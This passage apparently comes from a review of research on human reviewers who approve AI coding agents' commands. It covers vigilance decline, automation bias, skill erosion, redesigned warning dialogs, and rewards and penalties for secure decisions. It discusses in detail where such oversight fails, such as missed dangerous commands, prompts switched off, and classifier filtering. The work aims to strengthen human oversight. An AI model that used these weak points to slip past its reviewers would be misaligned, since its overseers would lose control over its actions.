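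Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they monitor. Some think sustained attention uses up a limited capacity. Others think monotonous work occupies people too little, so their minds wander. In many experiments, part of the decline is a shift in criterion, because observers who have gone a long time without a signal become more reluctant to report one. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of time from the effect of rarity, especially since most monitoring jobs involve both.

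The competing explanations suggest different remedies: rest if reviewers' capacity runs down, or more varied or more active work if monotony is to blame. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures that together address both possibilities: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks (including between work with and without AI), and shifts for long-running or high-stakes jobs.

The double jump on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment, but an agent's command stays on the screen until the reviewer responds, so a tired reviewer can still read it twice. She also does other things between prompts and has to return her attention to the agent each time, so fatigue may matter less than the effort of remembering what the agent was doing. We can't use the classic vigilance experiments to predict how large the decline would be in this kind of work.

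### Automation bias and complacency

The mechanisms so far would apply to any stream of prompts, whoever wrote them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount contrary evidence, but it depends on how the reviewer views the machine. Complacency, a closely related term, is monitoring a system too little because you assume it is working well.

Bengio and colleagues explain that, in studies of aviation and process monitoring, people overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its advice when it was wrong. A reviewer makes the first error if she assumes a command is safe because the agent raised no concern. She makes the second if she believes the agent when it says a folder can be safely deleted, even though the file listing shows otherwise.

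In a widely cited review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for most users of coding agents. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to train reviewers, but they don't rule out methods that change the task or its consequences.

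Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of attitude fits automation bias, but the effect of effort could occur without it, because people could recognise an error and still decide that fixing it was too much trouble. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

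Possible remedies include giving users an accurate idea of how well the system performs, holding them responsible for their decisions, and making them think slowly before they accept an answer. Early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, so a new reviewer might benefit from seeing the agent fail in her first week. Organisations could also run what some researchers call reliance drills, which test whether employees depend too heavily on AI.

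Another option is for the reviewer to record her own view before the agent gives its recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this so that the recommendation can't become her starting point. This is practical for a plan or a design decision, but for a shell command she would have to guess what the agent is about to run, and few people would put up with that 50 times a day.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

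The fall from 17% to 5% over a session in Anthropic's study fits all five mechanisms. By the time testers had answered 50 prompts, they had seen the same frame repeatedly and made progress with every approval. They had probably met no obvious danger, had been working for longer, and had watched the agent perform competently. To find out which mechanisms mattered, an experimenter would have to change one condition at a time. The table lists the results we would expect from each mechanism.

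| Mechanism | The prompt takes on a new look | The reviewer takes a break | The reviewer meets danger more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention returns | Attention partly returns | Little change if the prompts look the same |
| Learned approval | Little change | Little change | Fewer bad approvals, if she sees the harm they do |
| Rare danger | Little change | Little change | Catch rate rises, probably with more false blocks |
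| Decline over time on task | A brief improvement at most | Attention returns | Perhaps a slower decline |
| Automation bias and complacency | Little change | Little change | Improvement if she learns that the agent makes mistakes |

These are predictions, and several mechanisms may operate at once. A new look could also make people stop for reasons unrelated to habituation, such as surprise. Still, knowing the pattern can save a team some wasted effort. If reviewers do well every morning and badly by late afternoon, breaks are a sensible first step. If they are just as careless at nine on Monday morning, the team should look at what happens to people who refuse approval.

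### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Most of these mechanisms cause lapses that a rest, a new prompt or a few bad experiences might reverse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that overseeing also erodes reviewers' skill, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". That loss would be more worrying because it could last.

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the ironies of automation in 1983. When a machine does most of the work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, yet has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues start from this observation and apply it to agents. A developer who delegates her coding writes less, searches for less evidence and knows the code less well, but she still has to judge commands and changes in that code. People who start a new kind of work with an agent may never acquire the skill.

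AI agents add a feedback loop because companies often train and evaluate models partly on user approval. Tired reviewers approve explanations that sound fluent. If developers count these approvals as successes, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval doesn't reflect the quality of the work.

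Most of the evidence on lasting loss of skill comes from settings other than AI agents. The clearest example is a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI support. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. Examining patients with an AI aid also differs from approving the steps of an autonomous program.

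Other evidence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a brain-recording study that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people writing essays with a language model, but this does not measure lost skill. Bengio and colleagues describe a survey of 666 people in which heavy users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. However, participants rated themselves, and people who dislike demanding mental work may use AI more.

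There is little direct evidence from the use of AI agents. It includes interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which recorded shortcuts and a sense of distance from the code, and a 2026 workshop paper on how engaged software engineers are when they use coding assistants. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post as evidence that approving an agent's work is tedious. None of these sources tracks the same reviewers over months to see whether they become worse at spotting danger. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues label it as potential in their diagram.

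Anthropic's figures show lower catch rates later in a session, but that decline may disappear by the next morning. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents fixed about as many silent defects as occasional users. We might have expected frequent users to do worse if oversight quickly destroyed skill, but the study included only 36 programmers, and good programmers may have started using agents sooner.

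Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. This is a good reason to think that reviewing an agent's actions is harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with practice. Someone who reviews hundreds of commands might instead learn to recognise dangerous ones, at least if she finds out when she was wrong.

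A proper test would randomly assign developers to heavy or light use of agents for several months. Both groups would review the same kinds of planted dangerous commands and faulty code at the start, at the end, and after some weeks without agents. If the heavy users caught fewer of these problems at the end but recovered after the break, fatigue or habituation would be the more likely explanation, and rest or redesigned prompts might be enough. If they did not recover, they would need regular practice at doing the work themselves.

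## Can a redesigned prompt interrupt automatic approval?

A redesigned prompt can make people catch more dangers, at least over a few dozen exposures. The designs that stayed most effective let people approve only after they had retyped, or otherwise interacted with, the detail that showed whether the request was safe. The experiments used email attachments and software dialogs rather than agents' commands, which often have no single detail that shows this.

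Applied behaviour analysts call redesigning the prompt antecedent control, because it changes the cue and leaves the consequences alone. If the approve button always sits in the same place, a reviewer can press it without reading. *Making & Breaking Interface Habits* calls such fast, automatic responses to stable cues interface habits, and notes that design guidelines often assume they are beneficial. A save button that stays in place helps someone who saves a document 40 times a day, but in a security decision the reviewer's quick response may be wrong.

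### Dialogs that change their layout

Villamarín Salomón tried antecedent control on attachments by modifying the Thunderbird email program to ask a series of questions when users clicked on a risky one, such as a Word file. The first dialog warned that the file might contain a virus and offered three answers: the user didn't want to open it, found it suspicious but was curious, or had reasons to expect it. Curious users had to say what looked odd and then read why attackers use that ploy. They could not open the file. Users who expected the file saw a list of warning signs, such as a reference to a meeting they didn't remember, and could open it by stating that none applied.

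The dialogs were polymorphic, meaning that their options appeared in a new random order each time and the option that finally opened the file stayed inactive for a few seconds.

Participants played an office worker who selected job applicants in one scenario and processed insurance claims in the other. Each inbox held ten messages with Word attachments. The work required opening two of the attachments, and opening any of the other eight was an unjustified risk. Everyone completed one scenario with Thunderbird's ordinary dialogs and then the other with the new ones. The table gives the averages for 13 people.

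| | Ordinary dialogs | New dialogs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified attachments opened (of 8) | 6.31 | 4.15 | 0.003 |
| Justified attachments opened (of 2) | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Minutes to finish | 25.3 | 20.4 | 0.11 |

The catch rate rose from 21% to 48%, and only one person refused an attachment that the work required. But with just 26 justified decisions in each condition, we can't tell whether people became better at recognising danger or merely more suspicious. With a standard correction for zero counts, which adds half a case to each outcome, d' rises from 1.29 to 1.55. If that one person had opened the attachment, d' would have risen to 2.04, about three times the estimated gain.

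The way Villamarín Salomón chose his participants probably exaggerates the benefit. He recruited 18 people and excluded the five who had opened fewer than half of the unjustified attachments with the ordinary dialogs, because he meant the new dialogs for people with weak habits. People selected for a bad first score tend to do better the second time even if nothing changes. The five had opened 30% on average, so the average for all 18 was about 5.2 of the 8 attachments. If first scores did not predict second scores at all, the remaining 13 would have dropped from an average of 6.31 to about 5.2 without the new dialogs, and that drop is half of the observed improvement. The real share is probably smaller, since some people are consistently more careful than others.

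The dissertation states that this number of participants was necessary to reach statistical significance. If Villamarín Salomón kept recruiting until he got a significant result, the p-value of 0.003 overstates the evidence.

All participants also used the ordinary dialogs first. The researcher reasoned that they already knew these dialogs and had nothing to learn from them. But by the second scenario, participants had worked through ten messages, most of them suspicious, and may have guessed what the study was about. They were also playing a role, so they had no mailbox or employer of their own to protect.

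Even if the improvement is real, we don't know which change caused it. Thunderbird's ordinary dialog let people open or save the file without any warning. The new one warned of a virus, explained common tricks, shuffled the options and made people wait. A dialog with the same warning and questions in a fixed layout might have worked as well.

The timing of the improvement suggests that effort played a part. Participants became much more selective only after about three unjustified attachments. From then on, they opened such attachments about 36 percentage points less often than with the ordinary dialogs. Villamarín Salomón attributes this to participants having learned how much work it took to open one. That work follows the decision to accept, so it acts more like a mild punishment than a changed cue. Shuffling might also need a few exposures to take effect, because people have to see the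 options more than once to notice that they move.

The participants tolerated the dialogs without much enthusiasm. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their comfort with receiving such guidance in future at 3.7, but the helpfulness of the questions at 2.4 and how far they had followed the guidance at 2.5. The dialogs stayed effective across the eight unjustified attachments, but participants saw all eight in a single session. In the three-week app-store experiment, people who saw changing warnings still became somewhat less careful.

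### Forcing attention to the decisive detail

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) kept the layout stable and added "attractors", which draw users' eyes to the field they should base their decision on. Some attractors are only visual. Others, called inhibitive, block the risky option until the user has waited or done something, but leave the safe option available throughout.

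The researchers hired people online to review three browser games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Each of the 2,277 people who reached the dialog saw it once, in one of 12 designs. We can calculate d' from the published counts if we treat every refusal of the genuine publisher as a false block.

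| Design of the dialog | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the genuine publisher | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% | 0.07 |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.64 |
| Moving highlight, with a five-second wait | 69% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Moving highlight, then a swipe across the name | 68% | 33% | 0.93 |
| Retyping the publisher's name | 68% | 40% | 0.70 |

With the ordinary dialog, people refused the fake publisher hardly more often than the real one. The attractors raised the refusal rate for the fake by more than 20 percentage points and barely changed it for the genuine software, so they helped people tell the two apart rather than just making them more suspicious. Each figure is based on only about 90 people, too few to rank the four attractors. Some people who refused the genuine plug-in may not have wanted it, but random assignment should have spread them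 evenly across the designs.

Noticing the false name did not always stop people. Of the 31 who retyped it and then installed the software, 23 later picked the name out of a list. Retyping a name also makes it easier to remember, so some of the 23 may never have realised that it was suspicious. The rest approved the installation even though they had the information they needed, so a better attractor would not help them. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the misspelling often said that their antivirus software would protect them.

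A second experiment shows how friction can raise the catch rate without improving people's judgement. A game requested either harmless permission to store a website cookie or dangerous access to every file on the computer. With an ordinary dialog, people refused 49% of the dangerous requests and 43% of the harmless ones. With a moving highlight and a ten-second wait, they refused 81% and 76%. In both cases d' is about 0.16, so people refused more of both kinds of request without getting better at telling them apart. The groups that saw attractors had fewer than 40 people each. Only retyping differed significantly from the ordinary dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they were granting.

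The third experiment tested the attractors after many repetitions. Vance and colleagues cite its finding that only 14% of people noticed at once when a dialog's text changed. Participants spent up to five minutes answering "yes" to as many identical dialogs as they could. A field in each dialog showed how many they had dismissed. Halfway through, the field's text changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early.

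The yellow-on-black name, which was very effective on a single viewing, now made almost no difference. The first time the new message appeared, 15% of people responded, or 20% in a group that had seen only 22 dialogs beforehand. Among people who had seen the inhibitive attractors about 22 times, the share ranged from 44% for the highlight and swipe to 74% for retyping. However, these dialogs had nothing to do with security, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that people who found an attractor annoying had more reason to press "no" once they could.

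*Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that had seen few dialogs before the message changed. Without attractors, the share of people who responded fell to about a third with more repetition. Some attractors that imposed a delay also lost part of their effect. The two that made people interact with the changing text kept their effect even after many repetitions. A delay alone is probably not enough, because people can get used to it and look elsewhere until it ends.

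Inhibitive attractors slow people down. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because people had to learn the movement, but later ones took less than five. After practice, the swipe added three to four seconds per dialog, or about three minutes a day for someone who answers 50 prompts. Retyping took the longest, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest it may suit decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

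To use attractors in a coding agent, designers would have to decide which detail the reviewer should notice. For the installer, it was the publisher. A shell command has no publisher field, but software could often extract another useful detail, such as the server that will receive the data or the folder that will be deleted. The prompt could then require the reviewer to type the folder's name before approving the deletion. This wouldn't help if the danger lay outside the highlighted detail. In the browser game described earlier, players missed more than half of the harmful actions inside scripts with familiar names, and retyping a script's name would not reveal what the script does. A poorly chosen attractor could even distract the reviewer from the detail that matters.

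The wording of a message is another antecedent that designers can easily change. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which 120 people shopped online for a desktop wallpaper. Half saw a message saying they could win the maximum payment if they navigated safely, and half saw one saying they could lose part of it if they didn't. Their decisions, such as their choice of password and vendor, set the probability of a simulated attack between 5% and 65%, and an attack reduced their pay.

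People who saw the message about losing money behaved more securely than those who saw the other message. The experiment compared the two messages only with each other, so it does not show how much either helped compared with no message. Each participant made only one purchase. A prompt that mentions the possible loss of customer data might make a reviewer pause the first time, but there is little reason to expect the same wording to work the five-hundredth time.

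### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Attractors get people to look at a detail, but a reviewer may still accept the AI's judgement about it. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the idea with a simulated AI that gave advice on replacing ingredients in meals and was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

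With cognitive forcing, people followed wrong advice less often than when the AI immediately gave its recommendation and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this overreliance. People who enjoy demanding mental work also benefited more, so the method may be least effective for the people who need it most.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several forms of cognitive forcing for AI agents. Users could choose whether and when to see the AI's output. At high-stakes moments, the interface could prompt users to state the assumption behind their approval, or the evidence that would change their minds. The agent could also offer several courses of action rather than one to accept or reject. They did not test these proposals on people supervising agents, and they cite what they describe as initial evidence that users dislike such designs.

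A person can pick a substitute for white rice in a few seconds and then compare it with the AI's suggestion, but much of the work that language models now do can't be checked this quickly. To make a similar comparison for 300 lines of generated code, a reviewer would have to write much of the program herself. Cognitive forcing is therefore more practical for small questions that the reviewer can answer alone. A question that appears at every prompt could also become routine, because a reviewer who has to name her assumptions 50 times a day will soon have a stock answer.

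A developer could instead set the agent's limits once per task. Before the agent starts adding an export feature, she might list the folders it should need to change and the servers it should need to contact. The program would then interrupt her only when a command went beyond the list. The details of the list probably matter, since Yan's participants blocked less overreach after setting general rules for whole categories of action. But most of those rules told the agent to ask, which postponed the decision, and none referred to a particular task.

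If users dislike a prompt enough, they may switch it off. Suppose a new design raised the catch rate from 39% to 68%, as retyping did for the installer. If about 43% of users then turned prompts off, the catch rate across all users would fall back to 39%. This is a realistic worry for coding agents, since many Claude Code sessions already run without permission prompts. A company can forbid turning prompts off, but individual developers often choose their own settings.

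### Showing people fewer prompts

The simplest way to reduce repetition is to ask less often. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that learns which permissions a person grants and then decides for them. The researchers asked 205 people what personal data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations, and built a prediction model from their answers.

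The model predicted people's decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. When it answered only if highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it gave no answer for at least a quarter of the decisions. With no record of a person's earlier choices, it was right 66.9% of the time, and examples from one to four requests raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

These figures measure agreement with the user, whose decisions may be unsafe. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would make the same mistakes, and one trained on a reviewer who approves everything would learn to do the same. The approach is better suited to matters of preference, such as whether to share a date of birth with an airline, than to judging whether a command is dangerous.

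The alternative is to sort actions by possible consequences. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which the agent can act alone, and having software check properties that require no human judgement. An agent working on a disposable copy of a project could then edit and delete files freely, and ask for approval only before changing the original or sending data elsewhere.

The share of the remaining prompts that are dangerous depends on whether the software only approves actions or also blocks some. The table continues the earlier example of a reviewer who sees 50 prompts a day, 1 in 500 of them dangerous. It assumes that the software approves 90% of all actions and, optimistically, that it never approves a dangerous one. In the last row, the software also blocks 89% of the dangerous actions outright, the rate Anthropic reported for its classifier on clearly dangerous commands.

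| What the software does | Prompts per day | Share that are dangerous | Average working days between dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1 in 500 | 10 |
| Approves routine actions | 5 | 1 in 50 | 10 |
| Approves routine actions and blocks most dangerous ones | 5 | About 1 in 450 | About 90 |

In the second row, the reviewer has a tenth as many prompts to read and the same number of dangers to find. If rarity makes people careless, this should help. In the third row she also has few prompts, but danger is almost as rare among them as it was at the start, and she meets it about twice in 200 working days. The cases left for her are those the software failed to recognise, so they are probably harder than average. She also gets less practice, because she reads 5 commands a day instead of 50.

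Even so, the third arrangement may be much safer. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected only 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier had instead referred those commands to the testers without comment, and they had made the same decisions, together they would have stopped 13% of all the dangerous commands instead of 89%. People might take more care with a command that software had flagged, but relying on that would be unwise. It is safer for the software to block such a command by default and let the reviewer overrule it with a stated reason. The reviewer's skill then matters mainly for dangerous commands that the software doesn't detect.

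The same study gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts would be enough. Even early in a session, testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so if fewer prompts merely kept reviewers that alert, they would still miss about five in six. Reviewers who saw fewer prompts over the long term might do better than the testers, who may have started the session with old habits, but the prompts would probably have to change as well.

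Another option, suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, is for the agent to complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they fit. If 1 action in 500 is dangerous and the agent groups 20 at a time, about 1 batch in 25 contains a dangerous action. The reviewer has more reason to expect a dangerous action in each batch, but she has to find it among 19 harmless ones, and one careless keystroke approves all 20. Grouping also works only for actions that the agent can hold back or undo. It suits edits to a draft, but a message to a customer needs approval before the agent sends it.

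Yan tested filtering directly, and participants did no better when a model approved routine actions for them. But the ten-minute session was too short for them to tire of prompts or lose skill through lack of practice.

A better test would run for several months and randomly assign developers to three groups. The first would review every action, the second would review only consequential ones, and the third would do the same as the second but also practice judging examples for a few minutes a week. At the end, all three would review the same mixture of safe and dangerous commands. If filtering helps attention more than it harms skill, the second group should have a higher d' than the first. The second and third groups would see the same kinds of prompts at work, so a difference between them would show how much the weekly practice helped.

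## Does rewarding secure decisions work better than punishing insecure ones?

In small laboratory experiments, both rewards and penalties made people open fewer dangerous email attachments. Rewards seemed to work better at first, but the experiments differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Penalties did about as well once participants had watched a training video and received clearer explanations.

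Redesigned prompts don't change the consequences of a decision. Refusing a command still delays a developer's work, while approving it lets her continue. According to the operant account, she should check more often if checking brings a reward or careless approval brings a penalty.

### Praise and 70 cents for a correct decision

Villamarín Salomón turned the Thunderbird email program into a security-reinforcing application, his term for software that rewards people for secure decisions. *Using reinforcement to strengthen users' secure behaviors* (Villamarín-Salomón and Brustoloni, 2010) then presented the work to researchers in human-computer interaction. An organisation's security auditors send employees test messages, some with attachments they need for work and others with attachments nobody should open. The program distinguishes the two kinds by a hidden, digitally signed header. Only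 signed messages can earn rewards, so employees can't benefit from sending themselves suspicious files and refusing to open them.

When a user made the right choice, a line of praise appeared below the toolbar, with a link to an explanation of which risks the organisation considered acceptable. A balloon near the bottom of the window showed any money earned. Users didn't have to click to dismiss either message.

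Participants played the same office workers as in the experiment on changing dialogs, but each batch of ten messages now contained five justified attachments and five unjustified ones. They believed the study was about the usability of email programs. All 18 began with ordinary Thunderbird. Six already told the two kinds of attachment apart fairly well (d' above 1.02) and did not continue, while the other 12 went on to the version with rewards.

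During a learning phase, participants received praise for every correct decision and $0.70 for every second one. Opening a justified attachment and refusing an unjustified one both counted as correct. A wrong decision brought an explanatory notice but no penalty. In the maintenance phase, participants received praise for every second correct decision and money for every third, because an employer could not keep up the original rate. Someone who made no mistakes would have earned $3.50 for the first ten messages and $2.10 for the next ten. Seven participants returned for another ten messages an average of 40 days later.

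| | Ordinary program | Learning | Maintenance | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Average number of unjustified attachments opened | 4.08 | 1.33 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Share of unjustified attachments opened | 82% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
| Share of justified attachments opened | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Average minutes to finish | 26.2 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 |

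The learning column includes one person who kept making mistakes, received a second batch of ten messages and then left the experiment. We can work out from the published averages that this person opened 8 of 10 unjustified attachments, while the other 11 opened 8 of 55 between them. In the maintenance phase, those 11 again opened 8 of 55. The fall from 1.33 to 0.73 therefore comes entirely from one person's departure. The others neither improved further nor got worse when the rewards became less frequent.

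### How much did the rewards contribute?

Participants got better at recognising danger. Between the ordinary program and the maintenance phase, the catch rate rose from 18% to 85%, and nobody refused any of the 55 justified attachments. With the same correction for zero counts as before, d' rises from 1.5 to 3.4. Even if the true rate of refusing justified attachments in the maintenance phase was 5%, d' would be 2.7, so greater suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

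It's unclear how much of this improvement came from the rewards. The program also used the changing dialogs, with their questions about warning signs, and explained mistakes during the learning phase. In the earlier experiment with those dialogs and no rewards, the catch rate rose from 21% to 48%. The larger rise here could be due to the praise and money or to the explanations. Even the praise gave people information, because it confirmed that they had made the right choice. Villamarín Salomón attributes the improvement to reinforcement, but acknowledges that he didn't separate the effect of praise from that of money or test each schedule alone.

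As in the experiment on changing dialogs, leaving out the more careful people, six in this case, exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Even if those six had opened no unjustified attachments, the average for all 18 would have been 2.7 out of 5. Complete regression to that average would have lowered the other 12 people's average from 4.1 to 2.7, but it fell to 0.7. Selection therefore explains less than half of the improvement.

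Practice is a more serious problem, because everyone used the ordinary program first, then worked through at least ten more messages with the same types of risk. They finished each batch faster than the one before, which suggests they were getting used to the task. The first line of praise also revealed what the experiment was about. No comparison group handled the same messages without rewards, so we don't know how much people would have improved anyway.

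A better experiment would give two groups the same dialogs and tell both whether each decision was right, but give only one group praise and money as well. If that group did better, the rewards would have helped beyond the feedback alone. For reviewers of AI agents, the experiment should also use varied commands, because a short list of email warning signs is easier to learn than all the ways a command can do harm.

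### What happens when the rewards stop?

Villamarín-Salomón and Brustoloni (2010) report that the strengthened behaviour does not extinguish after several weeks in which people don't use the program. However, testing extinction requires withdrawing the rewards, and in the session after the break participants still received praise for every second correct decision and money for every third. The experiment therefore measured how well they retained the behaviour over a break. This can help an employer decide whether staff need retraining after a holiday, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company cancelled the rewards.

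The order of the messages makes the session even less informative about extinction. The first two attachments were justified, so anyone who worked down the inbox and opened both would have earned praise before reaching a dangerous one.

The perfect score after the break may also partly reflect which participants came back. The average and standard deviation for the maintenance phase fit only one pattern, in which one participant opened all five unjustified attachments, three opened one each, and seven opened none. Seven people returned after the break. If they were the seven who had opened none, they did as well as before, and the group average fell to zero because the other four stayed away.

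Di Nocera and Tempestini (2022), in *Getting Rid of the Usability/Security Trade-Off*, tested the effect of introducing and then withdrawing rewards, but on only one person. A 23-year-old woman sorted 90 emails a day, 30% of them suspicious, and had to enter a password for each one. After three days, she began to earn a point for each correct answer. Ten points let her sort ten emails without the password. Her ability to tell suspicious emails from safe ones (d') rose during the three days with points and fell when the researchers withdrew them for another three days.

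This is a small token economy, a system in which people earn tokens for a desired behaviour and exchange them for something they value, in this case convenience. Psychologists first used token economies with psychiatric patients and later in many other settings. Di Nocera and Tempestini suggest that secure systems will always be somewhat inconvenient, so designers might as well use relief from that inconvenience as a reward.

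Comparing one person with and without a reward helps separate the reward's effect from that of practice, which simply training a group does not. If the woman had improved only through practice, she should have kept improving after the points stopped. Her decline suggests that the rewards mattered, but that their effect may not outlast them. She might equally have declined because she lost interest after six days of sorting emails. Di Nocera and Tempestini say the test is not conclusive, and they list the best reward schedule and how long the effect lasts among the questions still to answer.

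A coding agent could offer a similar reward for correct decisions, but if the reward were fewer approval prompts, the reviewer would gradually stop reviewing. It would be safer to let her skip a small chore, such as retyping a folder's name before a deletion, while she still read and decided on each command. Retyping the name may be what makes her notice the folder, though, so an employer would need to check that her catch rate didn't fall when she skipped it.

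### Can rewards undermine the wish to be careful?

Some developers read commands carefully because they take pride in their work. Paying them to be careful might weaken that motive. In Edward Deci's early experiments, students he had paid to solve puzzles later spent less of their free time on them than students he had not paid. One explanation is that people start to see the payment as their reason for doing the task, and lose interest when it ends. Another is that being paid makes them feel controlled.

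During the 1990s, two groups of psychologists combined the results of many such experiments and reached different conclusions. Judy Cameron and David Pierce found that rewards did little harm to intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. They saw a negative effect mainly when people expected a material reward for doing a task, however well they did it. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that expected material rewards reduced people's later interest even when the reward depended on finishing the task or doing it well.

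Much of the disagreement is about which experiments to group together. Deci and his colleagues concentrated on interesting tasks, since a reward can hardly reduce interest in a task that people already find dull. Cameron and Pierce replied that employers and teachers often use rewards because a task is dull, so an overall verdict has to include dull tasks. The two sides also disagreed about how to classify rewards for good performance, because some reflect how well a person did while others go to everyone who takes part. Both sides found that praise could increase interest, though Deci and his colleagues warned that it can also feel controlling.

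The dispute may matter little for most approval prompts, since few people enjoy reading dozens of shell commands a day. It matters more for work that depends on curiosity, such as investigating why an agent opened an unexpected file or reporting an oddity that no rule mentions. If a company pays only for correct answers to approval prompts, reviewers may start to treat everything else as unpaid work.

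The two accounts differ on what happens when the rewards stop. If extinction is the only effect, a reviewer should drift back towards her original level of care. If the reward has also damaged her motivation, she could end up less careful than she was before the programme. The danger is greatest for people who were already careful, whom Villamarín Salomón left out. An employer who rewarded everyone would include them, so a trial should measure their behaviour before, during and after the rewards.

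Training can also appeal to motives that people already have. Chen (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Improve Security and Privacy Intervention Design*, reviewed studies of autonomous motivation in organisations. Autonomous motivation means acting because the behaviour seems worthwhile or interesting, rather than because of outside pressure. Chen then used Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory to design two kinds of training against phishing, one based on group discussion and the other on role play. Each training group had 35 employees, as did the control group. Employees in both training groups reported more simulated phishing emails than the control group. This shows that training can work without payment, but Chen didn't compare the two. The training also taught skills, so we can't credit the whole effect to motivation.

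### Suspensions and fines

For the opposite approach, Villamarín Salomón built an insecurity-punishing application. It used audited dialogs, which warn people that an auditor may check their answers. Before anyone opened a risky attachment, the application warned that an unjustified answer could lead to a suspension or a fine. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón had already studied such dialogs in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (2007).

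In the experiment, the program checked the answers automatically. Seven seconds after someone opened an unjustified attachment, it locked them out of their email for three minutes and displayed a notice about the failed audit. A second mistake locked them out for six minutes, and every later one locked them out for six minutes and took $1 from their pay. Restarting the program did not end a lockout.

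Eight people took part, but one was already careful and did not continue. The other seven used ordinary Thunderbird for one batch of messages and the punishing version for another, with eight unjustified attachments and two justified ones in each batch. The average number of unjustified attachments they opened fell from 5.29 to 2.14, so the share they left unopened rose from 34% to 73%. They opened all the justified attachments. Most of the change came after participants had opened two unjustified attachments, which is consistent with their learning from the penalties.

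The participants disliked the punishing version, rating their willingness to recommend it to a friend at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.4 for the rewarding version. Some thought the penalties were unfair. They had trusted a message because it appeared to come from a colleague, and the auditors' notice did not explain well enough that an attacker could have forged the message.

Villamarín Salomón compared the two experiments and concluded that rewards reduced unjustified risks more than penalties did. The difference was statistically significant, but he had not randomly assigned people to rewards or penalties. The rewarded group had more room to improve, since it caught 18% of unjustified attachments at first and the penalized group caught 34%. By the end of their first phase with the new software, the rewarded group caught 80% and the penalized group caught 73%. The groups also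 handled different mixtures of messages, and the software that gave rewards explained mistakes better.

People in the rewarded group also finished sooner, but punished participants may have worked just as quickly when they weren't suspended. Based on the number of mistakes they made, we estimate that suspensions took up about 10 of the 28 minutes they needed on average.

A penalty must also meet conditions that are hard to achieve with coding agents. Drawing on earlier research, Villamarín Salomón explains that punishment should follow soon after the behaviour, be strong enough to matter and be hard to avoid. Employers should announce it and carry it out. If a leak is discovered weeks later, a penalty comes too late to be useful, and developers can avoid all penalties for bad approvals by turning approval prompts off.

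### Learning from someone else's reward or penalty

Much of the frustration with penalties could come from having to make a mistake to discover the rule. In the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory, people can also learn by watching what happens to someone else, called a model. They have to pay attention, remember what the model did and be able to do it themselves. Seeing the model rewarded or penalised gives them a reason to copy or avoid the behaviour.

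Villamarín Salomón made two videos about an office worker called Jack. In the rewarding video, about ten minutes long, Jack receives a message supposedly from an online shop. He nearly opens the attachment, then remembers that he never gave the shop his work address. The program praises him and pays him a bonus, two colleagues admire it, and his boss congratulates him.

In the punishing video, which lasts about seven minutes, a message offers Jack a gift card for filling in a survey. He thinks it looks suspicious but opens the attachment anyway, because he expects technical support to get the blame for any virus. The program suspends his email, and his boss tells him off.

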